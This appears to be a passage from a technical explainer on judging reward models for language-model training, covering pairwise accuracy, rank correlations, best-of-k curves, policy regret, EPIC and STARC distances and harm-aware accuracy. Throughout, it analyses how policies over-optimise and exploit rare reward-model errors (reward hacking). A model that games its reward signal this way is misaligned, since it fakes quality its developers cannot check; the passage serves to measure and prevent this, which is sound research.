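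The simulation probably makes full rankings look better than they are, because it assumes that every comparison takes the same effort and that annotators have a consistent order in mind. Real annotators get tired, and someone who compares five long reports has to remember all of them. Real preferences can also form a cycle, for example if A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on tone, and C beats A on length.

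### Ranking chatbots instead of answers

Papers also use Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho to check whether a reward model or judge ranks whole language models correctly. The judge compares answers from many language models, each model gets an overall score, and researchers compare the resulting ranking with a trusted one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), for example, scores judges by the Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

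Frick and colleagues calculated both kinds of measure for PPE. Its human preference pairs come from 20 chatbots, so each reward model has an accuracy on individual pairs and also ranks the 20 chatbots. The team then checked which measure predicted the Arena scores of the nine chatbots they had trained with different reward models. Accuracy did best, while the rank correlations had almost no predictive value. In the published scores, the correlation with the Arena scores is about 0.71 for accuracy, −0.05 for Spearman's rho and 0.06 for Kendall's tau.

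| Reward model or rule | Accuracy on pairs | Spearman's rho over 20 chatbots | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 | – |

Of the nine trained reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks the 20 chatbots best but has the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. The chatbot trained with it scored 1178, no higher than the untrained one. Leaving this model out raises the correlation for Spearman's rho only from −0.05 to 0.14, so this one case doesn't explain the result. With only nine reward models, though, the 95% interval around −0.05 runs from about −0.69 to 0.63, so the data don't rule out that the measure is moderately useful.

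A reward model can rank chatbots well even if it ranks individual answers badly, because its mistakes average out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer chatbot X's answer to chatbot Y's on 60% of prompts. A reward model scores X's answer higher on 55% of prompts, independently of which answer people prefer. It agrees with people on 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 51% of prompts, when chance would give 50%. Over enough prompts, though, it will almost always rank X above Y.

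Recognising the stronger chatbot doesn't help in training. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the reward model ranked 16 answers from a single Llama model, so there was no stronger chatbot to recognise. Wen and colleagues' rank correlations compare answers to the same prompt, as best-of-n and RLHF do, whereas PPE's compare averages over thousands of prompts. The two results therefore don't conflict.

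PPE's rank correlations are the right measure for comparing language models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post about PPE from the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, suggests using accuracy for tasks such as training and Spearman's rho for evaluating models. Similarly, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that language models judging mathematical answers reliably picked the better of two models, but it advises against relying fully on their individual verdicts.

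Even for that use, a high rank correlation can mislead. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, warns that correlations rise when the set of systems is large and varied, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. PPE's 20 chatbots range from a 7-billion-parameter open model to GPT-4o, so some of the comparisons between them are easy.

### Best-of-k curves

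A benchmark can test selection directly when a program can check the answers. For the correctness part of PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from the same language model. For every k from 1 to 32, they plotted how often the reward model's highest-scored answer out of k was correct. A second, upper curve shows how often at least one of the k answers was correct. If 30% of a model's answers are right, the upper curve is 1 − 0.7^k, or 83% at k = 5.

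The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the same kind of data without requiring a choice of k. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers that score above a threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, as the threshold is lowered. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) interprets the area as the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. For one prompt, this is pairwise accuracy over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer. PPE rescales the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, then treats each score as the probability that the answer is correct.

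A best-of-k curve can distinguish between reward models that have the same AUC and accuracy. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and two reward models rank correct answers above wrong ones with one exception each. Model P gives its highest scores to some wrong answers, which make up 1% of all answers. Model Q gives its lowest scores to some correct answers, which make up 1.5% of all answers. Both models have an accuracy and an AUC of 97.5%.

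| Answers to choose from (k) | P picks a correct answer | Q picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |
| 32 | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 37% | nearly 100% |

With two answers, the results are equal because picking from two is a pairwise comparison. As the number of answers grows, P becomes more likely to pick one of the rare wrong answers that it overrates, so its curve rises and then falls. This fall is over-optimisation, as in some of Wen and colleagues' best-of-n curves, and it happens even though P ranks 39 out of 40 pairs correctly.

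The full ROC curve would show the difference between P and Q, although the area under it doesn't, because P's curve starts with wrong answers and Q's with correct ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the more general point that how much a sampling method loses depends on both the ROC curve and how well the generator covers the good answers.

Frick and colleagues reduce each best-of-k curve to three numbers: its highest point, its value at k = 32, and its average squared distance from the ideal result. The highest point hides over-optimisation because it leaves out any later fall in the curve. On the coding test MBPP+, always picking the longer answer is right in only 31% of pairs, yet PPE lists a best-of-k score of 0.57 for this rule. That score must be close to the value at k = 1, when there is only one answer to pick from. Comparing the highest point with the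 value at k = 32 would show how far the curve has fallen by then.

In the experiment with nine trained chatbots, the curves didn't predict Arena scores better than simpler measures did. Averaged over the five correctness tests, the published scores correlate with the Arena scores at about 0.59 for best-of-k, 0.63 for AUC and 0.60 for accuracy. Frick and colleagues point out that the curves may be more useful for training methods that are more prone to over-optimisation than DPO. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with PPO and human votes. A curve that stops at 32 answers also can't show errors so rare that they would appear only during long training.

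### Scoring by the weakest category

An average can also hide a weakness on one kind of prompt. PPE divides its human preference pairs into overlapping categories, and Frick and colleagues used six of them: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar answers. They put the scores in every category on a common scale, so that a reward model's worst category is the one where it does worst compared with other reward models. They then summarised each reward model by its score in its best category, in its worst, or at points in between. For nearly every measure, the correlation with the Arena scores rose as the summary moved closer to the worst category. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80, near the worst category.

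Nemotron-4-340B-Reward fits this pattern. Its accuracy is slightly above the average of the nine in instruction following and mathematics but well below it in coding, and it produced the lowest-rated chatbot. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B doesn't fit, because it is below average in all six categories but still produced the fourth-best chatbot.

The improvement is small. Calculated from the published category accuracies of the nine reward models, the correlation is about 0.71 for the average across categories and 0.76 for the weakest category, but nine models are too few to establish that difference. The weakest category also gives a noisier score than the average. PPE has 2,564 mathematics prompts, so accuracy in that category has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the lowest of six such figures tends to be one that chance has lowered. Still, category accuracies require no additional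 scoring, and a developer who sees that a reward model is weak at coding can leave coding prompts out of the training set.

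## Can the loss from training on a reward model be estimated in advance?

The loss can be estimated only roughly in advance. If a reward model's errors are random and evenly spread over the policy's answers, its accuracy gives a good estimate of the loss. But real errors may be concentrated in a few answers that the reward model badly overrates, and accuracy on a test set that contains hardly any of those answers is a poor guide to the loss.

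### Policy regret

Policy regret is the ground-truth reward that developers lose by training on the reward model instead of on the ground truth. Let J(π) be the average ground-truth reward of the answers that a policy π gives. Wen and colleagues adapt a definition from reinforcement learning theory, and compare only policies whose KL divergence from the starting policy is below a limit λ:

regret(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

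The maximum and minimum are the average rewards of the best and worst policies within the limit. If the best policy has an average reward of 3.0, the worst has −1.0 and the trained policy has 2.0, the regret is (3 − 2)/(3 + 1) = 0.25. Regret ranges from 0, when the trained policy does as well as the best policy within the limit, to 1, when it does as badly as the worst.

Without the limit, the best policy would always give the single best answer to each prompt. Real training stops long before reaching that policy, so even a policy trained on the ground truth would have large regret. The limit separates the loss due to the reward model from the loss due to stopping early.

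Regret is the quantity developers want to know because it measures errors only by their effect on the policy. A reward model can misorder many pairs without causing any regret if the policy never gives the answers in those pairs.

Computing regret requires the ground-truth reward, because every term in the formula depends on it. People can rate a trained policy's answers to estimate J(π), but nobody knows how to find the policy that achieves the maximum. Even in simulations, where the ground truth is available, Wen and colleagues found the definition impractical and used the normalised drop ratio instead. J(π) is also unavailable before training, so an estimate made then can only use the reward model's errors on some sample of answers.

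### The simplest link to accuracy

The noise model used earlier for best-of-n sampling also links accuracy to regret. In that model, the score is the ground-truth reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If s² is the variance of the reward and v² that of the noise, let

d = s² / (s² + v²)

An answer that scores c points above average then has, on average, a ground-truth reward only d × c above average. If training raises the reward model's score by 2 points and d is 0.5, the ground-truth reward rises by 1. The correlation in the earlier formula equals √d, so the accuracy is

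accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π

Wen and colleagues give the same relationship as an integral, which they call too complex to solve analytically:

accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ [1/(s√π)] × e^(−x²/(4s²)) × Φ(−x/(v√2)) dx

Here x is the difference in ground-truth reward between two answers, and Φ(−x/(v√2)) is the probability that noise reverses their order. The integral has a simple solution. If we divide the difference in reward and the difference in noise by their standard deviations and plot them as the two coordinates of a point, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The reward model misorders the pair if the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(v/s). They cover arctan(v/s)/π of the circle, so the accuracy is 1 − arctan(v/s)/π, which equals the formula with the arcsine.

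At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, so half of the apparent gain is real. That half is about 71% of the gain the policy could have had by training on the ground-truth reward, because noise spreads out the reward model's scores and makes them rise further during training than the ground-truth reward would. For normally distributed scores, a KL divergence of λ lets a policy raise the average of whatever it optimises by √(2λ) standard deviations. Training on the ground truth therefore raises the ground-truth reward by s√(2λ), and training on the reward model raises it by √d times as much. The share of the attainable gain is √d, as in the best-of-n table earlier, and the regret is (1 − √d)/2 whatever the limit λ.

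| Accuracy against the ground truth | Real part of the apparent gain (d) | Share of the attainable gain (√d) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 50% | 71% | 0.15 |
| 85% | 79% | 89% | 0.05 |
| 95% | 98% | 99% | 0.01 |

A benchmark accuracy has to be corrected for label noise before it is used in this table. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the earlier correction raises an observed accuracy of 75% to 81%, and the share of the attainable gain rises from 71% to 83%. The accuracy also has to be measured on pairs from the policy itself.

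### When errors are rare but large

Some of Wen and colleagues' results depart from the Gaussian model. The model covers only one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In this form, called regressional, high scores are partly due to luck, so the gain is smaller than it looks but never turns into a loss.

With heavy-tailed errors, which are mostly small but occasionally huge, it can turn into a loss. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers perfectly, but adds a random error to the other 1%, with a standard deviation ten times that of the ground-truth rewards. Its accuracy is 99.1%, and the Gaussian formula predicts that the policy will keep more than 99.9% of the attainable gain. Best-of-n sampling would actually give approximately these results:

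| Answers to choose from | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|
| 16 | 94% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,280 | 6% |

A sample of 16 answers usually contains none of the badly misscored ones. A sample of 1,280 contains about 13, and one of them almost always has the highest score, so the chosen answer is worse, on average, than the better of two random answers.

In best-of-n sampling, a systematic error such as a length bonus unrelated to quality lowers answer quality about as much as random noise of the same size. In RLHF it probably lowers quality more, because the policy has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others, and writing more earns the bonus on every prompt, while random errors on individual answers don't carry over. The policy can also produce answers much longer than those in the test pairs, so long that the extra text makes them worse.

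### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for a distance between two reward functions that puts an upper limit on the regret from using one in place of the other. The average squared difference between their scores doesn't work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it far from the original without changing which policies it favours. Two reward functions with tiny scores of opposite sign are close together but favour opposite policies.

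Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes "potential shaping", a kind of bonus that cancels out over an episode and so doesn't change the best policy. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′, the adjusted reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

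where γ is the weight on future rewards and the average E is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards are the same apart from a positive scale factor, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and γ is 0. The formula then just subtracts each prompt's average score, which removes the arbitrary offsets that Bradley–Terry training leaves. In the Gaussian model above, the regret equals the square of this distance.

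No such equality holds in general, but Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound. The loss of ground-truth reward, when the policy is optimal for the reward model instead of the ground truth, is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the ground-truth rewards. K depends on the test sample: neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the sample. As the distance approaches 0, so does the possible loss. But if training makes some answers 100 times as common as in the test sample, K is at least 100. With γ = 0, ‖R‖ = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound then allows a loss of 160, far more than any plausible loss with rewards of that size.

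STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance removes every difference that can't affect the ranking of policies in a particular environment, divides by the size of what remains, and measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward model rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, then

J(policy 1) − J(policy 2) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × distance

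with a constant U for the environment. This covers any two policies, not just optimal ones. They also prove a lower bound: for some pair of policies that meets the same condition, the loss is at least another constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC can't have a lower bound because it has to work in every environment. In one where actions have no effect, for example, regret is always 0.

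Skalse and colleagues also show that EPIC doesn't satisfy the upper bound in this form. Suppose two reward functions give the same enormous rewards to transitions that never happen, and opposite small rewards to transitions that do. If the sample includes the impossible transitions, EPIC can rate the two functions as nearly identical even though they favour opposite policies. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC's first step also uses rewards for transitions unlike those in the training data, and a learned reward function may be inaccurate there. For a single-turn chatbot, the first steps of EPIC and STARC can be identical, so STARC's main theoretical advantage matters less.

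In tests on small random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance, over 49,152 pairs of reward functions. These are much stronger than most of the correlations for accuracy in language-model training, but the researchers knew the ground truth and could calculate optimal policies.

Estimating a STARC distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the ground-truth reward and four others, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 for an equivalent reward function (whose true distance is 0), 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order was right, but the 0.90 estimate was too far off to give a sensible answer in the regret bound.

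Readers also need to check the scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that runs from 0 to 1 and gives about 0.5 as the score for unrelated reward functions. But if the version uses ordinary Euclidean distance, they should score √2/2, or about 0.71.

All these distances require ground-truth scores, or a stand-in for them. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if a large reward model is within 0.05 of the ground truth and a small one is within 0.10 of the large one, the small one is within 0.15 of the ground truth. Even without ground-truth scores, if two reward models are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the ground truth. Two reward models that are close together may still both be far from it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar reward models is more likely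 to be right, but their similarity is weak evidence when they all learned from similar preference data.

### Low error with high regret

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to make their own method fail. In a maze task, it matches the ground truth everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. They measured its EPIC distance on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two.

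| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Ground-truth return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On the first two samples, Mirage looks better than the reward function learned from preferences, but the policy trained on it does worst of all. Only the mixture shows this, because its trajectories get around the wall as the expert's do and then leave the direct route to the goal.

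*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose the trained policy has the highest average reward-model score of all the policies within the KL limit, and that neither it nor the policy with the highest ground-truth reward within that limit gives any answer more than K times as often as it occurs in the test data. If the reward model's average absolute error on the test data is ε, its average error on either policy's answers is at most Kε, so the loss of ground-truth reward is at most 2Kε. A low error therefore guarantees a low loss if K is small, but not if training makes answers common that were rare in the data.

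A limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy can still allow a large loss, even when the reward model is very accurate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is terrible, but the reward model gives it a huge score. About 0.2% of pairs contain such an answer, so the accuracy can still be 99.8%. A KL limit of 1 lets the policy raise the share of terrible answers from 0.1% to 22%. With a limit of 2, the share can reach 39%, and with 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, it can reach 100%. To prevent such an increase under a KL limit of λ, the share of badly overrated answers would have to be far below e^(−λ). A test set can't confirm that for large λ, because at λ = 10 it would have to show that fewer than one answer in 22,000 is badly overrated.

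The amount of training data gives a rough idea of how far it makes sense to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the average gain from M comparisons is at most

s × √(2 × min(λ, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, and letting the policy drift further than that doesn't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum gain by only about 12%.

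In a test with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula's shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain. But the formula gives the most that any method could gain from the data, and a particular reward model may achieve less. A reward model with one bad blind spot may fail much earlier. Nobody knows p for real prompts, either.

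### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Distances between reward functions concern which policies a reward model favours, but not how quickly training reaches them. Dividing all scores by 1,000 gives an EPIC distance of 0 and yet can make training much slower, because it lowers the reward variance. Some errors have the opposite effect and make training faster than the ground truth would. Shang and colleagues classify errors by what they do to a policy during training without a drift penalty:

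| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | Harmful: the policy may learn to give the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling score, and the policy gives it more often than the best answer | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it for a long time |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average at the start | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
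| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Harmless, unless training lasts long enough |
| A middling answer gets a low score, and the policy gives it more often than the best answer | Can be helpful: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The helpful case follows from the update rule given earlier (probability × distance from the average score). Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, a middling answer has reward 0.8 and probability 30%, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the middling answer's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, 26 times as fast. The policy soon gives the middling answer nearly every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, and the rare best answer has little influence on further training.

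If the reward model wrongly gives the middling answer −1 too, only the best answer scores above the average, so only its logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time in training if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the answers share no features. When the best and middling answers are similar, learning one helps the policy learn the other, so the middling answer may not be an obstacle.

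They also tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half points sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. But in some cases the half points worked and the stricter reward failed.

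The classification treats rare answers with wrong scores as harmless, although such answers ruined the policy in the earlier examples. The results differ because optimisation was stronger in the earlier examples. Best-of-1,280 sampling finds rare answers directly, whereas gradient training barely changes their probability at first because it starts so low. But the proof that these answers are harmless requires an exponentially smaller starting probability as training gets longer, so it gives no guarantee for a long training run.

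### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used these results to modify accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

score of the rejected answer < max(score of the chosen answer, policy's average score for the prompt)

Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 1.0 on average. A reward model that gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6 gets credit despite the wrong order, because training would push both answers down. It gets no credit for scores of 1.2 and 1.4, because training would push the rejected answer up faster. If there are several rejected answers, each one has to meet the condition. Calculating the average requires sampling some answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training.

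Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy, so the two need different baselines. If the test answers come from the policy and the reward model scores them at random, half above the average and half below, the expected harm-aware accuracy is 62.5%. A reward model that scores all the test answers below the policy's average gets 100%, however it orders them. This could happen if the test answers come from chatbots that are older and weaker than the policy.

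To find out whether the new measure predicts training results, the team trained four policies, two from the Llama family and one each from OLMo and Qwen, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each with 13 reward models in turn, three times per combination, and used ArmoRM as the ground truth. Besides the rank correlation with the gain in ground-truth reward, they calculated how much a developer would lose by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. This is the selection regret:

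selection regret = 100 × (best gain − gain with the chosen reward model) / best gain

If training on the best of the 13 reward models raises the ground-truth reward by 0.40 and training on the most accurate one raises it by 0.30, the selection regret is 25%. Unlike policy regret, selection regret compares the chosen reward model only with the other 12, so it can be 0 even when all 13 are poor.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and a lower selection regret than ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar with different prompts, another ground-truth reward model and a GPT model as the judge. Giving more weight to pairs whose answers the policy is likely to give didn't consistently help. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the theory supports harm-aware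 accuracy better than these results do.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Shang and colleagues think better predictions are hard to make because benchmarks lack many of the prompts and answers that matter in training, and because a ranking contains only coarse information about the ground-truth reward. More pairs from the right source would help with the missing prompts and answers, but not with the coarseness of rankings.

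### Trying the reward model out

A developer can also measure the loss on a small scale. The cheapest trial is best-of-n sampling with the actual policy. For example, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, the reward model scores all 8,000, and people compare the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a random answer to the same prompt. These 500 comparisons give a win rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. A second reward model can score the same 8,000 answers, so only its highest-scoring answers need new human comparisons.

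| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the Gaussian formula | Labelled pairs from the policy | Rare large errors, systematic errors |
| EPIC or STARC distance | Ground-truth scores, or a stand-in, on a broad sample of answers | Answers outside the sample, speed of training |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Labelled pairs, some samples from the policy | Rare answers, size of the errors |
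| Best-of-n trial | Many answers per prompt, judgements of the chosen ones | Answers the policy rarely gives, effects of score size |
| Small training run | Computing time, judgements of the new policy's answers | Later over-optimisation, differences between small and large policies |

The trial measures a real gain in quality and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it covers only answers that the policy already gives fairly often. In the heavy-tailed example, best-of-16 still achieves 94% of the attainable gain. Increasing n reveals more of the rare errors but requires more scoring. Wen and colleagues needed about 35 million scores to run best-of-1,280 with ten reward models on 2,733 prompts.

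Best-of-n also doesn't account for the sizes of the scores or any mismatch between the reward model and the policy. A developer who used it to choose a reward model would have picked one of the Llama-based models that did badly in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

Only a training run includes these effects, but a poor result may come from the training settings instead of the reward model. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good result can be misleading too. Suppose the true order of three outcomes, from best to worst, is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B. The policy behaves perfectly as long as A is available, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst outcome.

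This happened in their maze experiments. One method learned a reward function and a policy together, and that policy scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the same learned reward function scored −27.3, because the reward function had worked only for the moves the first policy made.

Short runs favour reward models that train a policy quickly, even if those models fall behind later, as happened in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiments. A smaller policy isn't a safe substitute for the real one either, because the best reward model depends on the policy.

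A short run is more informative if the developer saves the policy at several KL divergences from its starting point and has people compare each version's responses with the original's. If the reward score keeps rising while the win rate levels off, the policy has probably begun to exploit the reward model's errors. The KL divergence at that point suggests a limit for the full run.
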